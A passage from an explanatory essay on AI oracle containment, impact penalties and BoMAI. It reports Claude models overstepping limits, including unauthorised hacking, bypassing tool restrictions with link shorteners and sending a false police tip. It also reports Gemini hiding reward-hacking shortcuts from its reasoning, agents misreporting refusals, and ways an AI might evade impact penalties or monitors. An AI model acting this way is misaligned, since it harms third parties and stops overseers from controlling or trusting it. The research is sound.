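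Armstrong thought this risk was greatest when the oracle leaves its learning stage, because its concepts may change meaning in a new role. Software that moved from steering a slow body to advising on the economy would have a new task and new ways to affect the world, but its keepers would still be relying on its old idea of "inside".

A limit that depends on a system's situation can also fail if the system is wrong about which situation it is in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability, which Anthropic runs without the cyber safeguards of its public models. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

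The false instructions explain only part of what happened. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude wasn't in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. However, the models never went beyond trying to solve the exercises or tried to hide the evidence, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic considers such offensive actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack.

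It also seems rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The failure rate can't be calculated as four in 481 million, because Claude had no opportunity to fail this way in most of those transcripts. The first stage of the search passed on only 9.2 million for closer review, those with enough signs of internet access.

A low rate of misconduct in normal use is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unusual conditions, which can bring out behaviour that hardly ever appears otherwise. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. But in coding tests where researchers wrote the opening of the response, it went on to behave destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the older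 Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring and the coding tests measured different kinds of misconduct, and starting a model's response for it is artificial, so the larger figures don't predict how often either model would misbehave in normal use.

Training that removes one failure may leave others in place. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models had resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. It also describes other kinds of cases, including an agent that altered records and one that hid a change to some code. The people running an oracle would want to know whether the model had learned to respect limits in general or only to behave well in scenarios like those tested.

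### Claude on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed some more everyday failures, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

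Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the hacking incidents. But at least one was the kind of action that could have done harm. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

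The link-shortening cases are the most direct evidence on whether a trained system will follow the spirit of a limit. Claude's tool had restrictions, and Claude found a workaround that they didn't cover, much as an oracle might exploit a gap in the wording of a rule. Claude may not have grasped that the restrictions were there for a reason, or it may have grasped this and given more weight to finishing the task. These explanations call for different remedies, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which is right.

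Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). A Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), adds that the ban applies until the company is confident that it can control its agents. According to the article, Anthropic also said that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. Cutting access was a return to capability control, since it prevents a model from misusing the live web regardless of what the model has learned about websites. It was also the kind of simple precaution that Armstrong preferred to elaborate safeguards.

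An oracle of the kind the 2012 paper describes would never have had the connection, so these incidents don't show that a boxed oracle would get out. They also don't test the signal, the wheeled body or the tick, because Claude learned its limits in quite different ways. Claude went too far in finding things out, as it had been asked to do, and wasn't trying to gain freedom. The incidents are still a warning for an oracle's keepers, because an oracle with a difficult question and too little computing power would have a similar reason to overstep, even if it had no wish to leave its box.

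### Learning what the judge will accept

Training by feedback also gives the oracle practice in influencing whoever provides the feedback. Armstrong warns that it will learn which responses bring rewards and build an extensive model of "the complex system – us" that gives the rewards. This practice is especially dangerous in an oracle, because its best chance of escape is to persuade its keepers.

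When a system is trained to keep its wheeled body within an area, a sensor at the edge can deliver the punishment automatically, so there is no human judge to mislead. Human judgement is harder to avoid when the system is trained to answer honestly or to leave out nothing important. An answer that only looks honest to the judge then gets the same reward as an honest one.

Models reason about how people will assess them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has described an increase in "metagaming", its term for reasoning that goes outside the story of a task to consider feedback or oversight. The increase appeared in tests of alignment and ability, and in games. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, and Apollo Research considers it useful for many purposes. But a model needs it to get around monitoring, and may stop putting it into words as training continues.

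An accident at Google shows how training can hide the signs of a behaviour without removing it. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, during one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

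Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives further details, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same run, the features of the model's solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew at that rate, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

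| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | about 89 | about 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | about 11 | about 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, anyone who judged the run by the words the model used would have thought shortcuts were becoming much rarer when they were becoming more common. The penalty probably caused the drop in remarks about hacking, since such remarks stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning.

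The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. It doesn't prove that the model meant to conceal anything, because a penalty on certain words can make them rarer without any plan to deceive. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

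The run did not involve a box, and a physical barrier would contain an oracle whether or not it mentioned its plans. But training an oracle to stay inside would raise the same difficulty. If its keepers punish it whenever a detector picks up a stray radio signal, the oracle might learn to send no signals or to send only those the detector misses. Both behaviors would earn the same reward.

Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An oracle's keepers could follow the same principle by installing a second detector whose readings don't affect the rewards. Those readings would remain useful evidence only if the keepers responded to them carefully. If they scrapped every version of the oracle that the second detector flagged and trained another until one passed, they would be selecting for versions that this detector misses too.

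## Penalising effects on the outside world

Training teaches a system to avoid the kinds of harm its trainers thought to punish. An oracle's designers could instead lower its score for any large change to the world, however it came about. The 2012 paper called for an oracle with only a "limited effect upon humanity", and suggested tying its motivation to proxies, measurable signs that human life is going on as usual. One was the Dow Jones average, an index of American share prices. Trading would stop if everybody died, so an oracle that lost points when the index moved abnormally would have a reason to keep people alive.

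A takeover could leave the index intact, though. Computers calculate it from recorded prices, and an oracle that controlled those computers could keep publishing plausible figures after all the traders had died. It could also keep the traders alive and working while it ran everything else. Even a well-behaved oracle would have a reason to prop up share prices during an ordinary crash.

Later researchers replaced the single proxy with an impact penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the system's score when it changes the world relative to some baseline.

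### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong's forum post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* starts from a simple idea. If an AI has changed very little, then learning whether anyone switched it on should hardly help us predict the future. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, turned this into a utility function:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here *u* measures how well the AI does its task, such as making paperclips, *R* measures the AI's impact, and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts. The task score must have a maximum, and the AI must be able to get close to it fairly easily. Otherwise the AI could always offset a larger impact by making more paperclips, just as the value of saving unlimited simulated people could outweigh any fixed penalty an oracle faces for leaving its box.

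The baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. To make that a real possibility, the start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. *X* is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬*X* is the event that it doesn't. Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a box, to hide whether it is running rather than to confine it, so that people don't behave differently just because it exists.

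No running machine can leave every atom where it would otherwise have been, so the comparison has to ignore fine detail. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by millions or billions of very different variables, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io, and closing prices in Shanghai. If *V* is a set of values for these variables, one possible penalty is

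$$R = \max_{V}\,\big|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\big|$$

which is the largest change in the probability of any outcome.

Using probabilities avoids penalising the AI for accidents. Suppose it serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this swings a close election. The AI couldn't have foreseen the result, so its estimate of each candidate's chances is about the same with and without the breakfast. If it had planned the result, the two estimates would differ.

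In the following invented example, *μ* is 10 and one outcome has a probability of 0.020 if the AI stays off.

| Plan | Task score *u* | Probability of the outcome | *R* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| A: make a few paperclips | 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.89 |
| B: take over a steelworks | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −2.8 |

The AI chooses plan A. Since *u* can't exceed 1, any plan with an *R* above 1/*μ*, here 0.1, scores less than doing nothing.

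The variables don't need precise definitions, which is an advantage over "stay inside the box". A closing price can be defined as the signal on a particular wire, whatever that signal would mean in a world without a stock exchange. Nobody has to measure the variables either, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. Every extra variable multiplies the number of possible combinations, and Armstrong and Levinstein hope this makes loopholes harder to find.

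But with so many combinations, the formula above stops working if *V* is a full list of values. Forty yes-or-no variables have about a trillion combinations. If all were equally likely and the AI made one variable certain, half the combinations would double in probability and the rest would become impossible. No single probability would change by more than about one in a trillion, so the penalty would be practically zero. Adding up the changes gives 1 instead. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* added them up, and Armstrong and Levinstein offer using the largest change only as one option.

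### Importance and detectability

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how much *X* matters to a wide range of goals. Let 𝒰 be a large set of utility functions, and 𝓕 a large set of facts that could be true whether or not the AI came on. Then

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\; S \subset \mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, \neg X)\big|$$

One function in 𝒰 might count living people, and another might measure the temperature of the oceans. The penalty is low only if, whatever else we know, learning that the AI was turned on hardly changes the value we expect any of these functions to have.

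Another measure depends on how hard the AI's effects are to detect. If nobody can now tell whether a supposed resident of nineteenth-century London existed, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, the measure uses an ideal reasoner who receives randomly chosen data about the world 50 years later, a little at a time. Let *ρ* be the share of the data the reasoner needs before the evidence favours *X* or ¬*X* by more than ten to one. An AI that had rebuilt the world would leave traces everywhere, so a tiny sample would be enough. The paper sets *R* equal to *ρ*, but that would penalise the least noticeable AI most, so a working penalty would have to be something like 1 − *ρ*.

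Rewarding an AI for leaving no traces might encourage a cover-up. A reader of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* imagined an AI making a paperclip and then taking over the universe so that nobody found out about either. Armstrong replied that the penalty uses the AI's own predictions, which would include the takeover even if people never noticed it. He added that an AI that couldn't tell a future with a takeover from one without couldn't plan a takeover. The reader answered that a careful enough takeover might still have a penalty small enough to accept. Which of them is right depends on how the penalty is calculated. Adding up every predicted change leaves much less room for a cover-up than counting only the largest.

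### Letting a wanted effect through

An AI with no impact at all would be useless. One remedy is to start with a *μ* so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. This would work well in the example above, because plan A is the best choice for any *μ* between about 0.26 and 900.

But useful work often has large effects too. People may notice what the AI has done and talk about it, which could change economic policy or the future of AI research. Suppose this raises plan A's impact from 0.001 to 0.36. The AI then does nothing if *μ* is above about 2.6 and chooses plan B if *μ* is lower, so no setting leads to plan A. Someone who lowered *μ* gradually would see the AI switch directly from doing nothing to carrying out the dangerous plan.

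Armstrong and Levinstein therefore prefer to exempt the effect they want. For an oracle, that is its message, *O*:

$$R = \max_{V}\,\big|P(V \mid X, O) - P(V \mid \neg X, O)\big|$$

If the AI stays off, a backup system sends a random message, so any message is possible whether the AI is on or off. The formula compares the world in which the AI wrote the message *O* with one in which the same words appeared by chance. This discourages the AI from affecting the world except through its message. Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel" because the penalty doesn't make the message safe, and an oracle able to persuade people to release it could still do so.

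A safer exemption covers a result instead of a message. Suppose the keepers want to know which of a thousand shares will do best. If the AI is off, they pick one at random. Afterwards they announce whether their share beat all the others, and the penalty compares only worlds in which they announce success. Without the AI, they succeed one time in a thousand. The AI can make success far more likely without penalty, as long as the world looks like one in which the keepers were lucky. Advice that also helped the AI escape would be penalised, because it would make the world look very different. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of something that could have happened anyway.

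Their last scheme splits a large effect between two AIs. For example, somebody has to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Alice's designers make it care only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever Alice says, so giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact. The same applies to Bob, with Alice off. In fact both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can move around and see each other, because each could then see that the assumption it had to act on was false.

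### Relative reachability

Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments. The first well-known tests came from DeepMind, where Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by the options that an action destroys. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

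where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* if it follows the plan *π*, and *γ* is at most 1. A state the agent can't reach counts as 0, and one it is already in counts as 1. The penalty for being in state *s* instead of the baseline state *s′* is the average loss of reachability over all states, of which there are |𝒮|:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; z) - R(s; z),\, 0\big)$$

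A simpler penalty would measure only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. In one of DeepMind's small grid worlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, or take a longer route and push it to the right. Neither push lets the agent return exactly to where it started, so the simpler penalty was the same for both and the agent took the shorter route. Relative reachability penalised the push into the corner more, because it made many more states unreachable, and the agent took the longer route.

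Relative reachability only weakly distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, though it is supposed to do so. Ten vases, each either whole or broken, have 1,024 possible arrangements. If *γ* is 1, breaking the first vase puts half of them out of reach and adds 0.5 to the penalty. The second adds 0.25, and the tenth only about 0.001. An agent that has to break one vase would have little reason to be careful with the last few. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this if somebody knew the right weights.

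### Which baseline to use

Another grid world shows why the baseline matters. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a loss, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The problem disappears if the baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

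That inaction baseline caused a problem in the other world, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it was a lasting departure from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, predicts similar "offsetting" from a powerful AI asked to cure cancer with minimum impact. The AI could cure the patients and then make sure that just as many people died as would have without the cure.

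A stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has nothing to undo. But undoing an effect is sometimes useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for this when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, since a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash.

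Inaction is a much better baseline for an oracle than for a driver. If an oracle gives no answer, its keepers are in the same position as before, unless they depend on it in an emergency.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

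$$D(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{new reward} = R(s,a) - \lambda D(s,a)$$

*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could achieve on extra goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *R* is the ordinary reward for the task, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off can achieve far more than it could after a shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalise it for hiding.

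The extra goals can be random. Spilt paint gets in the way of almost anything one might want to do on a factory floor, including whatever the designers really wanted. Turner and colleagues expected to need an enormous number of random goals if achieving one had nothing to do with achieving another, but five were enough. Their table of results covers five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

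| Agent | Crate stuck in a corner | Person knocked into | Off-switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Moving pallet blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | no | no | no | yes | no |
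| Attainable utility, losses only | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Full method | no | no | no | no | no |

The full method had a perfect model of its tiny world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch, because it compared actions only one step ahead and missed most of the delayed effect.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried the method in SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The worlds had billions of possible states, and the agent had to finish its task without disturbing the green patterns. A single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, often worked well. In the most chaotic of four tasks, the agent caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 11%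 more reward. In another task it still caused three-quarters as many side effects, and in a third it caused 63% as many and earned less reward than the ordinary agent. With a high enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

### Helpers and very powerful systems

An agent can avoid some of these penalties by building another machine to do the work. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains how such helpers undermine attainable utility preservation, among other penalties. Suppose the agent builds a helper that pursues the original task with no penalty, and the agent then does nothing for ever. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for doing nothing, and the helper's later effects count as part of the baseline because they would happen anyway. The agent might be penalised for building the helper, but it can keep this penalty small if its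 own abilities stay about the same.

The penalty over billions of variables is harder to evade with a helper. Its baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. That world contains no helper, so anything the helper changes counts against the AI. The AI could still build one but would gain nothing by it.

An oracle's natural helper is a program it writes for its keepers to run, and the exemption for messages brings the problem back in this case. If the message *O* contains the program, the penalty compares two worlds in which the keepers received the same program and presumably ran it. The program's effects occur in both worlds, so the oracle is not penalised for them.

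Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and set every listed variable itself. It could then give the variables the same probabilities they would have in a world without AI, perhaps by rolling dice to set the weather in Dhaka, and do whatever it liked with everything not on the list. The variables are meant to catch the AI earlier, since it would have to disturb some of them while gaining that much power. No one knows how many variables would be enough, or whether a superintelligence could gain power without disturbing any of them.

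The AI also calculates *R* with its own probability estimates. If it can alter the part of itself that makes these estimates, it can make its impact look like zero. Many low-impact AIs could also have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein think that making each AI indifferent to the others would deal with this problem.

### Side effects in today's agents

Such penalties have not become a standard way to control language models. One reason, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), is that the existing measures work only if an agent's designers can observe the state of its environment. Designers can do this easily in a grid world but cannot do it on the internet. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains that researchers have mostly looked for harmful effects by testing language-model agents, while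 other software blocks risky commands, including some that are hard to reverse, as the agent works.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. It defines a side effect as any change that the user didn't authorise, however small, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user asked to cancel one. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous, even though the models had instructions to ask in such cases. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were about equally good at the tasks, but their rates were 7.5% and 23.9%. Stronger models have since replaced several of those tested, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

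*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models and found that their ability to recognise when not to act was largely independent of their ability to solve tasks. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

The closest recent descendant of attainable utility preservation comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each action that an agent is considering. The penalty adds up how far their scores differ from those they give a safe default action, *a*₀:

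$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The system takes the action with the highest value of *U* − *λ*Δ, where *U* is now the agent's own score for the action. It then adjusts *λ* according to what happened:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here *ℓ* is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, *α* is the violation rate the operators will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.1, a violation raises *λ* by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions cancel out one violation. Because *λ* changes after each action, the operators don't need to guess the right strength in advance.

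Overman and Bayati tried this on a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which people have labelled the unethical choices. Without a penalty, the agent's violation rate was 21.5% and its average reward was 54. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5. In a test on software repairs, violations also stayed close to the targets.

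The method suits frequent, minor failures. It learns from violations and relaxes after a run of good behaviour, so it can't protect against an escape that only has to happen once. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. It also needs a default action that is known to be safe.

### Whether human values come back in

An impact penalty looks like a non-moral constraint. Libertarians and communists could agree on a list of a billion variables that have nothing to do with right and wrong, such as the rotation of Io. They could also agree that abolishing private property would be a large change, while disagreeing about whether it would be good.

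Lindner and colleagues argue that designers still have to say which effects are bad. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the strength of the penalty wouldn't help, because every kilogram of waste would still count the same. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so cost nothing.

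Values enter the other measures too. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights on states from human feedback, and Armstrong and Levinstein want their set of utility functions to include approximations of what people care about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what the agent can still do rather than what people can, so the penalty could miss an agent that takes away someone else's options while leaving its own untouched. The paper proposes protecting people's power to affect the world instead, but designers then have to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's.

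A penalty on changes to the outside world may miss small harms, even if it covers very large ones. A plague that killed most of humanity would change Shanghai share prices, the lights visible from space and thousands of other variables that nobody chose for moral reasons. The deaths of everyone in one remote village might change none of them. To make the penalty cover those deaths, someone would have to decide that the villagers matter and add a variable for the village.

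A penalty meant to rule out catastrophe can require few moral judgements. Its designers need to list things that might matter, but they don't have to rank them or say which way they should change, so it would be much easier to write than an ethical code. The penalty can also be crude, because if it is too strict, the oracle's keepers lose only some answers. But using the world as it would have been without the AI as the baseline favours existing arrangements, and people who are badly off under those arrangements may not agree that leaving things as they are is the safe choice.

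## A sealed room and a short-sighted agent

The 2012 paper suggested a very high discount rate to make slow schemes for gaining power almost worthless to an oracle. If a result loses half its value for each minute of delay, one that arrives in an hour keeps only

$$0.5^{60} \approx 8.7 \times 10^{-19}$$

of its value, less than a billionth of a billionth. A plan that pays off in an hour would have to promise more than 10¹⁸ times as much as an immediate answer. If the oracle's score for any result has a ceiling, it will hardly ever find such a plan.

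The 2012 paper recognised a flaw in this suggestion. A short-term goal can take the form "act now as if pursuing long-term goal X". The oracle then gets its reward immediately for each step towards X, so discounting makes no difference. Similarly, a person who enjoys putting money aside will build up a pension without thinking about old age. Training might produce such a goal, even though nobody would write one into an oracle on purpose.

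Discounting also only reduces the value of later events in the outside world. A physical barrier can reduce it to exactly zero.

### A door that ends the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed to value only the rewards in its current episode, which ends before the door to its room opens. The design, called Boxed Myopic AI or BoMAI ("myopic" means short-sighted), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode consists of a fixed number of these exchanges, *m*. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, which ends the episode and then opens the door, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining exchange. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which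 locks the door again.

At exchange *j* of episode *i*, the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\right]$$

which is the total reward over the rest of that episode and nothing beyond it.

Suppose an episode has 60 exchanges. After 20 of them, the agent could persuade the operator to leave the room and start a program that would take over the world's computers. Opening the door would fix the remaining 40 rewards at 0, so the agent would earn at most 20, while it could earn up to 60 by giving good answers. The program would run too late to increase the agent's reward, so the agent would have no reason to take over the world even if it knew exactly how.

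The low-bandwidth oracle that picks shares also counts its reward one episode at a time. But it waits a week to see how the shares perform, so its reward depends on what happens outside during that week. BoMAI receives its last reward of an episode before anyone can leave the room.

Because the room is sealed, the designers don't have to teach the agent what counts as a copy of itself, where the box ends or which effects are deliberate, as they would with a written definition of "stay inside the box". The objective depends only on the numbers that the operator enters, and the walls keep outside events from changing them. A copy running on another computer therefore can't raise the reward for the current episode, whether or not it counts as the same oracle.

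### A mentor who does the exploring

Learning agents need to try unfamiliar actions to find out what works. A powerful agent that experimented freely might do something catastrophic just to see whether it brought a reward. BoMAI leaves the experiments to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who sometimes chooses the agent's actions for a whole episode. The probability that the mentor takes over is

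$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta \, \mathrm{IG}_i\}$$

where IG is the amount the agent expects to learn from the episode, about both the world and the mentor's way of choosing actions, and *η* is a constant that the designers set. If *η* is 0.1 and the agent expects to gain 2 units of information, the mentor takes over with probability 0.2.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent needs the mentor less and less:

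$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_i^2\right] < \infty$$

The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. The probabilities are squared because the mentor's chance of taking over is proportional to the expected information gain, and the agent gets that gain only if the mentor takes over. If the squares added up to 5, the probability of the mentor taking over could exceed one in ten in at most 500 episodes. The agent might still call on the mentor occasionally forever, but the probability would approach zero.

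Their main result about intelligence is that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{i \to \infty}\ \big(V_i^{B} - V_i^{h}\big) \ge 0$$

Here *V^B* is the reward BoMAI can expect in episode *i*, and *V^h* is the reward the mentor could expect in its place. In the long run, BoMAI does at least as well as the mentor at whatever the operator rewards. Cohen and colleagues suspect it would do far better, because an ideal reasoner would learn much more than people do from the same observations, but they haven't proved this.

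Both theorems assume that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true description of the world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions. To guarantee this, the list would have to be enormous, and the agent would have to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody can build BoMAI as written. Cohen and colleagues hope that practical designs can include its safety features.

### Rewards stored in silicon

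The argument about the door has a gap. The operator's rewards are stored as numbers in the computer's memory, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, call "a famously mutable substrate". The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the memory finally contains. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that later changed the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does, so that experience can't rule it out.

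The designers therefore give the correct kind of belief a head start. Each of the agent's hypotheses, or world-models, is a program that predicts what the agent will observe. The program has only *ℓ* cells of memory for predicting events during an episode, but unlimited memory between episodes. A world-model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can leave all its calculations about that world until later. If a world-model makes this episode's reward depend on later tampering, it has to work out those outside events before it can predict the reward, and this should take more cells. The agent starts by giving each world-model *ν* a weight that shrinks with every cell:

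$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

With *β* = 0.1, a world-model that needs 20 extra cells starts with a weight 10²⁰ times smaller. The 2021 version of the formula also counts the program's internal states, which could otherwise store information without using any cells. Doubling the number of states counts as one extra cell.

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the reward it predicts for an episode doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode bring about. Their safety theorem is

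$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\exists\, i_0\ \forall\, i > i_0:\ \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big) = 1$$

where *ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾* is the world-model that the agent considers most probable at the start of episode *i*, and uses for planning. By making the memory penalty strict enough, the designers can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like that, from some episode onwards, the agent plans only with benign world-models.

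The proof first shows that the agent's favourite world-model eventually predicts the results of its actual behaviour almost perfectly, and then that, under a strict enough penalty, this world-model probably needs no more memory than the true one. The next step is an assumption, called the Space Requirements Assumption, that any world-model this accurate but not benign needs more memory than the true one. If this assumption holds, the favourite must be benign.

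The assumption sounds reasonable but is far from obvious. Modelling a room and the world around it should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But a rival world-model only has to be accurate about the actions the agent actually takes, so it might save memory by being crudely wrong about the rest, while the true world-model has to be right about all of them. The assumption holds only if these savings are never large enough to offset the extra memory needed to model the outside world.

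The evidence for it comes from a public leaderboard of programs that play simple simulated games, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each of ten games, Cohen and colleagues took the smallest neural network that performed above the median and compared the width of its largest hidden layer with the number of variables describing the game. Games with more variables mostly had wider networks. The network for Pendulum, which has three variables, had a width of 8, while those for the two games with 24 variables had widths of 400 and 1,600. The fourfold difference between those two suggests that width also depends on how hard a game is, or on what the programmers happened to try. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

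A stricter penalty also gives the true world-model less starting weight, because that model needs memory too. This loosens the guaranteed limit on how often the agent will need its mentor.

### What the operator can judge

Neither theorem rules out the agent manipulating the person in the room. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, and being correct helps only as far as the operator can tell. An operator who is shut in with a superhuman persuader and can't consult anyone outside is poorly placed to resist manipulation.

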